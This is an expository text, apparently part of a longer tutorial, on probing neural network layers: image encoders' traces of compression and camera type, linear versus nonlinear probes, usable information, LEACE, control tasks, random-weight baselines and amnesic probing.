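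The camera test used 730 objects and scenes, each photographed once with a smartphone (nearly all from 2018 or later) and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, an encoder had to find the other photograph of the same object or scene among a set of distractor pictures. All 47 encoders did worse when the distractors came from the same type of camera as the given photograph. One encoder dropped from almost perfect to below 85% when the distractors came from that type instead of the other.

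Rashtchian and colleagues had concluded that transformation information does not interfere with class information. They trained a nonlinear probe to predict both labels from a shared hidden layer, and its class accuracy on plain images was never more than 0.4 points below that of a probe trained on class alone. The two findings are compatible because a trained probe can give little weight to the directions that represent compression, whereas a comparison of whole embeddings includes every direction. The harm therefore depends on both what the embedding contains and how engineers use it.

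### Why some encoders keep more

Masked training and matching altered views are both self-supervised, but they had opposite results in these studies. MAE has to represent fine detail to reproduce the missing pixels, while DINO's training favours discarding that detail because its outputs must be similar for views with different colours and blur. Existing encoders usually differ in both training task and augmentations, so it is hard to tell which matters more.

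Ramos and colleagues tested the effect of augmentation by training the same caption-matching network with and without random colour changes, greyscale and blur. These augmentations greatly reduced accuracy in identifying compression, sharpening and resizing, and had a smaller, less consistent effect on identifying cameras. Augmentation can't fully explain why an encoder represents such transformations weakly, because SigLIP, another encoder trained on captions, represents JPEG compression weakly without heavy augmentation.

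Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, found a similar effect in ResNet-50 networks trained to name ImageNet classes. They added the same three augmentations to an already varied set:

| Measured at the last layer | Chance | Usual augmentations | With the three added |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG setting | 17% | 37.3% | 30.7% |
| Size change | 33% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
| Camera manufacturer | 11% | 23.8% | 21.4% |
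| Object class, from similar images | 0.1% | 78.2% | 77.3% |

The gap in class accuracy between the two compression arrangements also fell, from 2.7 points to 1.4, although none of the added augmentations changes the JPEG setting. Blur probably works because it removes the fine pixel patterns that compression and resizing leave behind.

Stojnić and colleagues' main explanation for the traces is that processing correlates with class. If most photographs of one class come from a website that compresses them heavily, signs of heavy compression help predict that class. To test this, they assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG settings and recompressed the images. Each image received its class's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise. They trained a new ResNet-50 for each value of p.

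As p increased, linear probes identified the JPEG setting more accurately, and compression interfered more with the predicted class. The probes also got better at identifying size changes, camera manufacturer and lens aperture, none of which the experiment had tied to class. The network seems to have become more sensitive to fine pixel detail in general. At p = 0, the probes' accuracy on the JPEG setting was close to chance and lower than for a network trained on the original ImageNet.

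Random compression may also explain the p = 0 result in another way, because it works like an augmentation. Each class appears with every setting, which may teach the network to ignore the settings. Another experiment by Stojnić and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained a network on computer-generated images that all had the same JPEG setting, so the setting could not predict the class. A probe still identified JPEG settings 29.9% of the time, well above chance. They suggest that the image generator had copied traces from its own training data, but networks may also pick up compression unless training discourages this.

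The results for camera settings are less clear. Stojnić and colleagues trained networks on three sets of 6.4 million captioned photographs, in which camera settings correlated weakly, moderately or strongly with the subject. When the correlation was strong, the settings consistently interfered more with object recognition, but there was no clear effect on how well probes could read them.

Pooling should also matter, although none of these studies varied it alone. Averaging each feature map keeps the effect of changes to the whole image, such as compression, but loses position. This may partly explain why processing is so easy to detect from embeddings, which often come from such an average. Rotation by 90 degrees can also be detectable after averaging, because it turns vertical edges into horizontal ones and so changes which units respond.

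### Removing a trace after training

Stojnić and colleagues also reduced the traces in already trained encoders by adding one linear layer. They alternated between training a classifier to predict the JPEG setting from the layer's output and training the layer to make those predictions uninformative while keeping its output close to the original embedding. In a ResNet-50, the accuracy of a new linear probe fell from 37.3% to 31.2% for the JPEG setting and from 23.8% to 19.4% for camera manufacturer. Class accuracy fell by one point.

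An invertible linear layer can't change the accuracy of an ideal LDA probe, so the added layer must have either removed some directions or shrunk them so much that an ordinary probe could not use them well. The drop in accuracy alone doesn't show which of these happened.

### From layer to layer

Stojnić and colleagues tested whether the transformation becomes easier or harder to read on the way to the last few layers by fitting probes after each of the five blocks of several ResNet-50 networks. In all of them, the probes predicted the JPEG setting accurately after two blocks and even more accurately after the third. Accuracy then fell in the network trained on ordinary ImageNet, but kept rising in a network trained on images whose compression strongly predicted the class.

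The networks had the same architecture, so training, rather than depth or layer size, must explain why one curve fell and the other rose. Probes for size changes showed the same split, although size did not predict class in either training set. The fall in the ordinary network is consistent with the decline in Kharyuk and colleagues' sensitivity maps, but it is more direct evidence because the probes read activations.

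Vision transformers allow a cleaner comparison between layers because every block outputs the same number of activations. In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) tested how well a linear probe could predict each patch's position in a 14 by 14 grid. They shuffled the image patches so that the probe could not infer position from image content, such as sky near the top. Position is not a transformation, but shifting an object moves it to different patches, so the probe tests for information that a shift would change.

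Four of the networks add a position vector to each patch once, before the first block. These are the probe's accuracies at the input to several of the 12 blocks, with a chance level of 0.5%:

| Network | Block 1 | Block 3 | Block 5 | Block 7 | Block 9 | Block 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, larger training set | 100% | 100% | 95% | 45% | 27% | 8% |
| Supervised, AugReg | 100% | 100% | 99% | 86% | 67% | 35% |
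| Supervised, SAM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 94% | 91% |
| DINO | 69% | 97% | 90% | 80% | 73% | 69% |

The first three networks were all trained to classify ImageNet images, yet their accuracies at the last block range from 8% to 91%, so the training task doesn't determine how much position information remains. AugReg is a training recipe based on augmentation and regularisation. SAM (sharpness-aware minimisation) is a general training method that searches for weights where the loss stays low under small changes to them. The SAM network in the table comes from later work that applied the method to vision transformers without strong augmentation. The gap between AugReg's 35% and SAM's 91% is consistent with augmentation removing position information, but the recipes also differ in other ways.

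In other vision transformers, every block uses each patch's row and column to adjust how strongly it attends to other patches, and position is never added to the patches themselves. Position is therefore absent from the input to the first block and builds up over the next few blocks. Mannes and colleagues switched off the adjustment in the first six blocks and restored it in the last six. By the last block, 50–71% of the usual spatial structure had returned, measured by whether neighbouring patches had similar activations. A deep layer can therefore contain information that earlier layers did not pass on, because the network computed it again.

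*Explicit information for category-orthogonal object properties increases along the ventral stream* (Hong, Yamins and colleagues, 2016) reports that linearly decodable information about an object's position, size, pose, perimeter and aspect ratio increases along the chain of visual areas in the brain that supports object recognition. In the last area, the inferior temporal cortex, this information matched human performance. A neural network model of the same system showed the same increase.

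This need not conflict with the fall in accuracy for JPEG compression or patch position. Compression leaves small local patterns that the first layers can detect. An object's position in a cluttered scene is harder to read, because the network has to distinguish the object from the background before a weighted sum can give its location. In the small network, blur could therefore be easy to read from checkpoint 1 onwards, while a dog's position might become easiest to read from the full maps at checkpoint 3, just before averaging removes most of the position information.

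## Does a fall in probe accuracy mean that the information is gone?

A fall in probe accuracy does not by itself show that a layer has discarded information. Suppose the LDA probe for the transformation is right for 85% of held-out images at checkpoint 2 of the small network but only 30% at checkpoint 3, where chance is 25%. There are at least four possible explanations:

| State of checkpoint 3 | Evidence for it |
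|---|---|
| The activations contain nothing about the transformation | Every kind of probe stays at chance, and plain and transformed images produce the same spread of activations |
| The information is there, but no linear rule can read it | A nonlinear probe succeeds where several kinds of linear probe fail |
| A linear rule could read it, but LDA missed it | Another linear probe succeeds, or LDA does with other settings or labels |
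| LDA could read it with more data | Accuracy keeps climbing as the experimenter adds images |

These can also occur together. A layer might discard half of the information and put the rest into a form that LDA can't use.

### Information can't rise with depth, but accuracy can

Each layer computes its output from the output of the layer before it, so it can't add information about the picture. The data processing inequality states this formally. If T is the transformation label and h_l is the full set of activations at layer l, then

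I(T; h_{l+1}) ≤ I(T; h_l)

where I is mutual information. The same holds for the class label, yet class probes usually become more accurate with depth. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion and a printout of the bytes in an image file. The printout contains more information, but only the photograph would warn a person in time.

The inequality helps interpret some accuracy curves. If the transformation probe scores 85%, 30% and 80% at checkpoints 2, 3 and 4, the information must still be present at checkpoint 3, because checkpoint 4 has no other source for it. Likewise, if a probe does better at a deep layer than at an early one, the early layer must contain information that its probe did not use.

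This reasoning applies only to complete layers. The averages of checkpoint 3's maps can contain more information than the averages of checkpoint 2's maps, even though the full maps can't. In a ResNet, a probe inside a block misses whatever the shortcut carries around it. In some of the vision transformers that Mannes and colleagues studied, position enters the computation again at every block.

In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) gave language models written descriptions of a viewer turning left or right in a room. In models trained on both images and text, linear probes for the direction the viewer was facing improved until about layer 20 and got worse over the last eight layers. Yang and colleagues think the later layers shift from tracking the direction to choosing an answer. They reached the same conclusions with nonlinear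 probes, which makes it less likely that the later layers simply encode the direction nonlinearly. But they probed only the activations at the end of each instruction, so the direction may still have been present elsewhere in those layers.

### Usable information

Mutual information counts everything that a decoder with unlimited data and computing power could extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a quantity that counts only what a chosen family of decoders can extract. Call the family V. Let H_V(T | h) be the lowest average value of −log₂ p(T) that any decoder in V can achieve when it receives the activations, where p(T) is the probability it gives to the true label. Let H_V(T) be the lowest value without the activations. The usable information is

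I_V(h → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | h)

If V contains every possible decoder, this equals the mutual information. If V contains only linear probes, it measures how much a linear probe can learn from the layer.

Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. Anyone with unlimited computing power could recover the original text, so encryption removes no information in the ordinary sense. But a reader without that power can't use the message until someone decrypts it. Similarly, a layer can make information usable by a linear probe, or make it unusable without removing it.

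### Two groups with the same mean

In the earlier example, a unit tracks how far a picture is tilted. Half of the photographs are plain, and their activations follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0, 1). The other half are rotated left or right with equal probability, and their activations follow N(−3, 1) or N(3, 1).

Both groups have a mean of 0, so LDA stays at 50% even with unlimited data. Yet the groups barely overlap, since most plain photographs have activations near 0 and most rotated ones do not. Several other rules do better:

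| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| LDA on the activation x | 50% |
| "Rotated" if x is above 1.73 | 70% |
| Quadratic discriminant analysis | 90% |
| "Rotated" if x² is above 3 | 91% |
| LDA with separate labels for left and right | 91% |

The last rule works because the left, plain and right groups have different means. LDA puts one threshold at −1.73 and another at 1.73, and the experimenter then merges "left" and "right" into "rotated". So LDA failed on the original labels partly because they put two opposite changes in one class.

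The activation has about 0.67 bits of mutual information with the original label, out of a possible 1 bit. The usable information for linear probes is zero.

A network could easily produce such a unit from a layer on which LDA is accurate. Suppose the previous layer has two units, a = max(x, 0) and b = max(−x, 0). LDA gives them equal weights and is right 90% of the time. The next layer computes a − b, which equals x, and LDA's accuracy drops to 50%. But this step loses no information, because one of a and b is always zero, so x determines both.

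### The equal-means theorem

Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved a general version of this result in *LEACE*. A linear predictor computes scores b + w · h, while a constant predictor gives every image the same scores. They showed that no linear predictor achieves a lower loss than the best constant one, for any convex loss, if and only if all the groups have the same mean. A loss is convex if the loss at the average of two scores is never more than the average of their losses. Squared error is convex, and so is cross-entropy, which logistic regression minimises.

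If the groups have equal mean activation vectors and the loss is convex, no linear predictor can achieve a lower average loss than the best constant predictor. With a convex loss, replacing each image's score with the average score of its group can't increase the average loss. Because the predictor is linear, a group's average score is also the score of its mean activation vector. If the means are equal, this replacement gives every image the same score, which a constant predictor could also give.

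In the rotation example, label plain photographs 0 and rotated ones 1, and predict ½ + wx. The average squared error is

0.25 + 5.5w²

where 5.5 is the variance of x over all the photographs. The best choice is w = 0, which ignores the activation.

Conversely, suppose two groups have different means. If we start with the best constant predictor and add a small weight along the difference between the means, the cross-entropy falls, so a linear predictor can beat the constant one.

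The theorem does not cover accuracy, because the loss behind accuracy is not convex. Every wrong answer adds 1 to that loss, however far the score is from the threshold. A single threshold at 1.73 can therefore reach 70% accuracy. It is right for 96% of plain photographs, 90% of those rotated right and almost none of those rotated left. Cross-entropy penalises a wrong answer more heavily the further its score is from the threshold, so using x − 1.73 as the score gives about twice the loss of a constant guess.

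A linear rule can therefore beat chance even when the class means are equal, but LDA can't find it from the means, and logistic regression can't find it by minimising cross-entropy. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that a linear score can have an AUC different from 0.5 when the means are equal, because AUC depends on how the scores rank. In the rotation example, though, the AUC of x is exactly 0.5 because the distributions are symmetric.

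Combining several linear decisions can also get around the theorem. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) describes four clusters of points, one in each quadrant of a plane. If opposite quadrants share a label, the points with each label can have the same mean. A four-way linear probe can still identify the quadrant, which determines the label.

Belrose and colleagues used their theorem to design LEACE, a method that makes the group means equal while changing the activations as little as possible. He and colleagues applied it to four image encoders and photographs of faces, with labels for attributes such as high cheekbones. Averaged over 85 pairs of attributes, the results were:

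| Probe for the removed attribute | AUC, range over the four encoders |
|---|---|
| Linear, on the images used to fit LEACE | 0.5 |
| Linear, on new images | 0.538–0.554 |
| Small neural network, on new images | 0.863–0.903 |

The linear probe did slightly better than chance on new faces because LEACE equalises the means only for the images used to fit it. The neural network's scores show how much information can remain when a linear probe's accuracy is close to chance. But He and colleagues deliberately removed the difference in means in these encoders, so the gap between the linear probe and the neural network may be much smaller after an ordinary layer.

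### Checks that use linear probes

The simplest check is to add images. In the earlier example with 1,500 activations and 1,600 training images, estimation error cut LDA's accuracy from 84% to 57%. With 16,000 images, the same approximation gives 82%. Xu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error in estimated usable information. This bound typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of images, so halving it takes about four times as many images. More flexible families of decoders usually need more images to reach the same precision.

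Another kind of linear probe, or a different amount of shrinkage, may find a direction that LDA missed. It also helps to split any label that combines opposite changes, such as left and right rotation, or brightening and darkening.

A probe fitted within one class can detect changes that cancel across classes. If blur raises a unit's activation for animals and lowers it equally for vehicles, the plain and blurred groups have the same overall mean, but LDA fitted to the animals alone can still detect the blur. He and colleagues describe an extreme case with two independent yes-or-no labels and an activation that is 1 when exactly one of them is "yes". The activation alone gives no information about either label, but the activation and one label together determine the other.

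Averaging feature maps removes information that no probe on the averages, linear or not, can recover. An experimenter who averaged the maps should also run the probe on a coarse grid or on the full maps.

### Checks that use nonlinear probes

Quadratic discriminant analysis is the natural next step from LDA, but it estimates a covariance matrix for every group, which usually requires reducing the number of activations or applying shrinkage. A kernel support vector machine is more flexible. With the common RBF kernel, it classifies an image by its similarity to selected training images, so its boundary can curve around several clusters.

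Some real representations need such a probe. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists a recurrent network that encodes a word's position in concentric rings. Groups that form rings around the same centre can all have the same mean. The survey also reports that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, but this curved arrangement is not a problem because a straight line can separate any single point on a circle from the others.

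No single kind of nonlinear probe can reliably show that information is gone. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tried to remove sensitive labels, such as gender, from a language model's activations. After one attempt, their neural network probes were at chance, but a kernel support vector machine was about 80% accurate. When they reduced the number of dimensions, the neural networks did about as well as the support vector machine. The information was therefore still present after the attempt, and the networks had at first failed to learn how to predict the labels from the activations.

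The differences between probes can also be small. In one test of tweets in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), a neural network identified a removed label 52.9% of the time, a kernel support vector machine 56.0% and a nearest-neighbour probe 57.3%. Always guessing the more common label would be right 50.1% of the time. *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026) compares linear and neural network probes on image networks after attempts to make them forget information. On CIFAR-10, using the neural network probe instead of the linear one raised the recovery score from 83.3% to 86.7% after one forgetting method, but lowered it from 88.1% to 87.1% after another.

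Trying many probes and reporting the best test score makes a lucky result more likely, so the probe, like the amount of shrinkage, should be chosen using only the training folds.

### Reconstructing the picture and testing for absence

An experimenter can also try to rebuild the input from the activations. Alain and Bengio describe work by Mahendran and Vedaldi, who adjusted an image until its activations at a chosen layer matched the recorded ones, penalising rough images to keep the results looking natural. Alain and Bengio remark that, for certain tasks, a surprising amount of detail has already disappeared by the fully connected layers at the end of the network.

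For blur, a single reconstruction is hard to interpret because the penalty favours smooth pictures. A better test is to reconstruct the sharp and blurred versions of many photographs and check whether the two sets of reconstructions differ. If they do, the layer still contains information about the blur, but if they don't, the reconstruction method may have failed.

Showing that information is gone from a layer is much harder than showing that it is there. The clearest case is when every photograph and its transformed copy produce exactly the same activations, because then no decoder can tell them apart. Akbari and colleagues suggest another sign, the failure of a flexible classifier to fit even its training labels. After their full removal procedure, the training accuracy of a network with five hidden layers fell almost to chance. In wide layers, even a linear probe can usually fit random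 labels, so a good fit there doesn't show that the information is present. A failure to fit could also come from poor training, as their earlier result shows.

Even many failed probes cannot prove that the information is gone. Belrose and colleagues point out that activations could in principle contain a label in encrypted form, which no practical decoder could read. But there is no obvious reason why ordinary training would make an image network encrypt information about a blur, so the failure of several different probes, trained on plenty of data, is still fairly good evidence that the information is gone.

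### Why many researchers still prefer linear probes

Nonlinear probes can find more information than linear ones, but a strong enough decoder can recover anything computable from the input, as long as the layers have not destroyed it. Such a decoder might therefore do equally well at every checkpoint, which is the worry behind "decoding from the retina". *Pareto Probing* (2020) describes the widely accepted view that probes should be simple, because a complex probe may have learned the task itself.

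Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the opposite choice. Any probe gives a lower limit on the mutual information:

I(T; h) ≥ H(T) − (cross-entropy of the probe)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activations. The best-performing probe gives the tightest limit, so they would always use it, however complex it is. They see no difference between a probe learning the task and the activations containing the information.

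The argument by Pimentel and colleagues implies that if no two sentences produce the same activations, the language model BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentences themselves. They accept that measuring the total information would then reveal nothing about what BERT had done, and conclude that researchers need a formal definition of how easy information is to extract. Usable information provides one if the experimenter specifies the family of decoders.

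The strongest probe that the data can support is a sensible choice for testing whether information about a transformation is gone, while a linear probe is better for finding where that information can be recovered with weighted sums. Running both at each checkpoint helps to explain a fall in accuracy. If only the linear probe gets worse, the layer has probably changed the form of the information. If both get worse, some of the information may be gone. Both got worse after the projection head in the SimCLR network that Rashtchian and colleagues tested, so a change of form is unlikely to explain the whole drop there.

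## Does a high probe accuracy mean that the network computed or uses the information?

High probe accuracy is weak evidence that a network computed the information or uses it. The label may have been easy to read from the pixels, or any network of the same design may make it readable without training. An experimenter therefore has to compare the probe with probes fitted to the pixels and to an untrained network to find out whether the network computed the information. A layer can also contain a perfectly readable label that later layers don't use, so testing for use requires changing the activations and measuring how the output changes.

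### Control tasks

A probe learns from labelled examples, so part of its accuracy may reflect its own learning. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with control tasks. Their probes assigned each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, using the vectors that the language model ELMo computes for each word in a sentence. For the control task, they drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and used it wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might count as a verb in every sentence. Because these tags don't depend on grammar, a probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

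Selectivity is the accuracy for the real tags minus the accuracy for the random ones:

| Probe | ELMo layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 1 | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Linear | 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The widest probe does as well as the others on real tags, but it can learn almost any assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Layer 1 has slightly higher accuracy than layer 2 but clearly lower selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can identify individual words more easily in layer 1, which would help with both sets of tags.

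Photographs don't recur in new contexts as words do. If each photograph had its own random label, a probe tested on new photographs would perform at chance, however flexible it was. The control therefore has to use a property that several inputs share. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses position. Its probes predict which hidden states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will work when copied into another run, and early states work more often than late ones. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, so a probe can solve it only by recognising the position. Another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 of the main probes beat the second control, with an average AUC advantage of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, so they did not rely on position alone.

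In the small network, the experimenter could randomly assign one of four labels to each of the 40 combinations of class and transformation. Blurred dogs might get label 3 and blurred cars label 1. If the probe scores 70% for the real transformations and 35% for the random labels, it is probably relying on changes shared across classes rather than on 40 memorised combinations.

Pimentel and colleagues criticize control tasks because the random task doesn't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one tag in the control, so the best solution is a lookup table that guesses the most common tag for unfamiliar words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a method that probes a language model through prompts. The method scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. That gap, its selectivity, made it the worst probe in the comparison,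 although another test in the same paper indicated the opposite. The paper questions whether accuracy on random labels measures the probe alone. The table above supports this doubt, because the same linear probe learned random tags better from one layer than from the other.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose measuring the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, instead of accuracy. This number includes the bits needed to describe the probe, so a probe that memorises a long list of cases scores poorly even if its accuracy is high.

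### Comparing trained networks with random ones

A selective probe may still be detecting something that was already in the input. Two baselines help check this. A raw-input floor is the accuracy of a classifier given only simple measurements of the input. A random-weight floor is the accuracy of the same probe on an untrained network of the same architecture. The random-weight floor can be surprisingly high, as it was for Alain and Bengio's untrained digit network.

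*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares trained language models with 100 randomised versions of each, because a probe that is far above chance on a trained network might do as well on a random one. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to social situations. Correcting for the number of tests removes that kind of error, but it doesn't show whether a probe would do as well on a random network.

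Linear probes on the language model BERT predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative much more accurately than guessing at every layer. But their accuracy on the trained model was not significantly different from their accuracy on the random models at any layer, although the trained model's advantage tended to grow in the later layers. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers gave significantly higher accuracy than the random models.

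A third test predicted the latitude and longitude of named places from Pythia-160m's activations. Here the random versions kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers after them. The word vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 by the end of the random layers. The last layers of the trained model did significantly better than that. So the trained layers added something, but much of the geography was already readable from the word vectors.

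The p-value has the same form as in a permutation test, with random networks in place of shuffled labels, so a result below 0.05 requires at least 20 random networks. A layer that fails the test may still contain information about the label, since random layers can preserve much of the information in the input.

The result also depends on which layers are randomised. Randomising the whole small network shows what training contributed overall, while randomising only the third layer, with the first two left as trained, shows what training that layer added.

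### Floors, ceilings and headroom

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, puts a probe's score on a scale between two reference points. The floor is the best score that a chosen set of simple inputs allows, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The gap between them is the headroom, and the probe recovers this share of it:

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A negative U means that the simple inputs predict the label better than the probe does. Garg applied the scale to published probes of language models, with floors computed from the text or the moves that each model received. These are three of the results:

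| Label | Floor | Probe accuracy | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello square: black, white or empty | 0.80 | 0.74 | −30% |
| Othello square: mine, theirs or empty | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% |
| Truth of Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 94% |

The Othello floor uses a record of which player placed each disc, but it leaves out the flips that the rules require. The linear probe for black and white does worse than this record, so its accuracy is no evidence that the model tracks the board. The probe for "mine" and "theirs" does much better than the record, which is good evidence that the model represents the effect of flipping discs. The probe and floor tested on translations were both trained on statements comparing two numbers. The wording of those statements didn't help with translations, so the floor fell to chance, while the probe still worked.

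Other probes do little or no better than their baselines. Published probes for a user's age, gender, education and economic status scored 0.94–0.98, but a classifier given only the words of the conversation scored 0.92–0.98. For the location of places in New York City, the baseline R² was 0.33, while probes scored 0.22 on a smaller model and 0.36 on a larger one. The place names often contain boroughs or street numbers, so these scores don't show that either model has a map of the city.

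The floor depends on the classifier as well as the inputs. Garg's floors come from a set of linear and nonlinear methods, so they are hard for a linear probe to exceed. Underestimating the floor or ceiling makes U too large.

A probe's accuracy can also fall because the headroom shrinks. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several simulated studies into one estimate, then probed for the studies' overall precision. When sampling error began to dominate the data, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40. But the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the share of headroom recovered rose from 78% to 82%. The data had become less informative, but the model still represented about the same share of the information that remained. A class probe could lose accuracy on heavily blurred photographs for the same reason.

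### The floors in the small network

For the raw-pixel floor, suppose the experimenter fits a classifier to a few measurements of each picture, such as its average colour saturation, the squared differences between neighbouring pixels and the directions of its edges. LDA on the pixels themselves would set the floor too low, since it can barely detect blur. For the random-weight floor, the experimenter averages the results of 100 untrained copies of the network. All the numbers here are invented:

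| Label and checkpoint | Trained network | Untrained networks | Pixel measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformation, 1 | 86% | 84% | 80% |
| Transformation, 2 | 80% | 82% | 80% |
| Transformation, 4 | 70% | 78% | 80% |
| Class, 1 | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Class, 2 | 35% | 24% | 20% |
| Class, 4 | 60% | 26% | 20% |

At checkpoint 4, probe accuracy is 45 points above chance for the transformation and 50 points above for the class. Compared with the random-weight floor, it is 8 points lower for the transformation and 34 points higher for the class. With the pixel measurements as the floor and a ceiling of 100%, U is −50% for the transformation and +50% for the class. Training has made the class much easier to decode. The transformation is still easy to decode, but training seems to have made it slightly harder, and there is no sign that the network computed it.

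A layer that scores below the floor may still contain information that the pixel measurements miss. Conditional probing, which Garg discusses as the closest earlier method, checks for this by giving one probe both the measurements and the activations. If accuracy rises from 80% with the measurements alone to 88% with both, the activations add information that the measurements lack.

Each checkpoint needs its own baseline from a network with random weights. In one of Braun's comparisons, the baseline accuracy varied by 29.1 points across the layers of a single language model. The baseline also varied across random splits, 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as the results for shuffled labels did. The experimenter should therefore report the spread across untrained networks and splits rather than subtract a single average as if it were exact.

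### Rotation in vision-language models

Even if training made a label readable, the rest of the network may not use it. Vision-language models are useful for testing this because they pass an image encoder's output to a language model that answers questions. Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, tested both parts on rotated characters from 50 scripts. They gave a linear probe an encoder's activations for a character and its rotated copy, and the probe had to choose among nine angles from 10 to 90 degrees. On scripts the probe had not seen, it was right 78–93% of the time across four encoders, against a chance level of 11%.

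They then showed complete models two images and asked whether rotating the first could produce the second. Half of the pairs contained different characters, so chance was 50%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right 50.7% of the time, although the probe on its encoder had scored 83.3%. It answered "no" to nearly everything, and answered "yes" for only 2% of the rotated pairs. Idefics2, whose encoder had given a probe score of 78.3%, was right about 54% of the time, and on most scripts it answered "yes" to nearly everything. Nine people answered similar questions without a mistake.

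This gap shows that the model can answer incorrectly even when a probe can read the angle from the encoder. It is weaker evidence that the language model ignores the angle, because the probe and the model had different tasks. The probe had to name the angle for pairs that were always rotations of each other, whereas the model had to reject pairs of different characters and never had to name an angle. The probe also had labeled training examples, and the model did not. The probe was compared only with chance, so it is unclear how well a probe on raw pixels or an untrained encoder would have done. Its accuracy was close to 100% for 90-degree rotations, perhaps partly because these, unlike the other rotations, require no new pixel values.

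The wording of the question also affects accuracy. Qiu and colleagues gave the larger model Qwen2.5-VL-32B a choice between two statements instead of a yes-or-no question. For printed letters, accuracy rose from 53% to 90%, so most of that failure came from the way the model answered. For the 50 scripts, accuracy rose only from 52% to 65%, because the model recognised 89% of the rotated pairs but correctly rejected only 39% of the others.

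In another experiment, they left the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B unchanged and trained only the language model to describe sketches, with no questions about rotation. The model's accuracy on rotated sketches rose from 56% to 91%, so the encoder must already have provided enough information for the task. That information need not have been the angle, since a model can reject a sketch of a different object without measuring rotation.

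In *Rotated, but How Far?*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) compared models' answers with those of a probe that had the same input as the model's output layer. They used existing turntable pictures of real products and asked three models how far an object had turned about its vertical axis. The probe and the output layer were both linear classifiers applied to the final vector from which the model produces its answer. When the options were a small, medium or large rotation, the probe scored 17–19 points higher than the model's answers in all three models, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The probe was tested on objects it had not seen in training, and its advantage persisted when it was trained on a separate dataset.

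The probe was still far from perfect, scoring 15–32 on that scale. For exact angles it was hardly better than the model, so part of the failure comes from missing information. The models were also strongly biased toward certain answers. When choosing an exact angle, they picked 0, 90 or 180 degrees at least 92% of the time, even when they received no picture.

### Removing the label from a layer

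A direct test of use is to remove the label from a layer and run the rest of the network. Kharyuk and colleagues' masking experiment was a test of this general kind, but it altered the most sensitive positions and did not target a label's direction. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, remove whatever linear probes can read:

1. Fit a linear probe for the label.
2. Project the activations so that they no longer vary along the directions the probe uses.
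3. Fit a new probe to the result, and repeat until it is barely better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Run the rest of the network on the altered activations and measure its performance.
5. Remove the same number of random directions from the original activations and compare.

One round of removal is often not enough. In the earlier example with two correlated units, LDA uses the direction (1, −0.9). After the experimenter removes it, a new probe on the remaining direction still does better than chance, misclassifying about 40% of the images. Removing the difference between the group means, (1, 0), would reduce every linear probe to chance in one step, which is the idea behind LEACE and its equal-means theorem.

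Elazar and colleagues tested BERT, which predicts words in a text. They altered the vectors just before its output layer. Without any changes, it predicted the correct word 94% of the time when the word was visible in the text:

| Label removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word accuracy, label removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
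| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Removing information about the part of speech did far more damage than removing 264 random directions, so BERT's output layer probably depends on that information or on something closely related. The start of a phrase was also easy to decode, on a task where always guessing the more common answer is right 59% of the time, but removing that information did no harm. For grammatical relations, the procedure removed 738 of the vector's 768 dimensions, which could leave little information of any kind, and removing random directions did almost as much damage.

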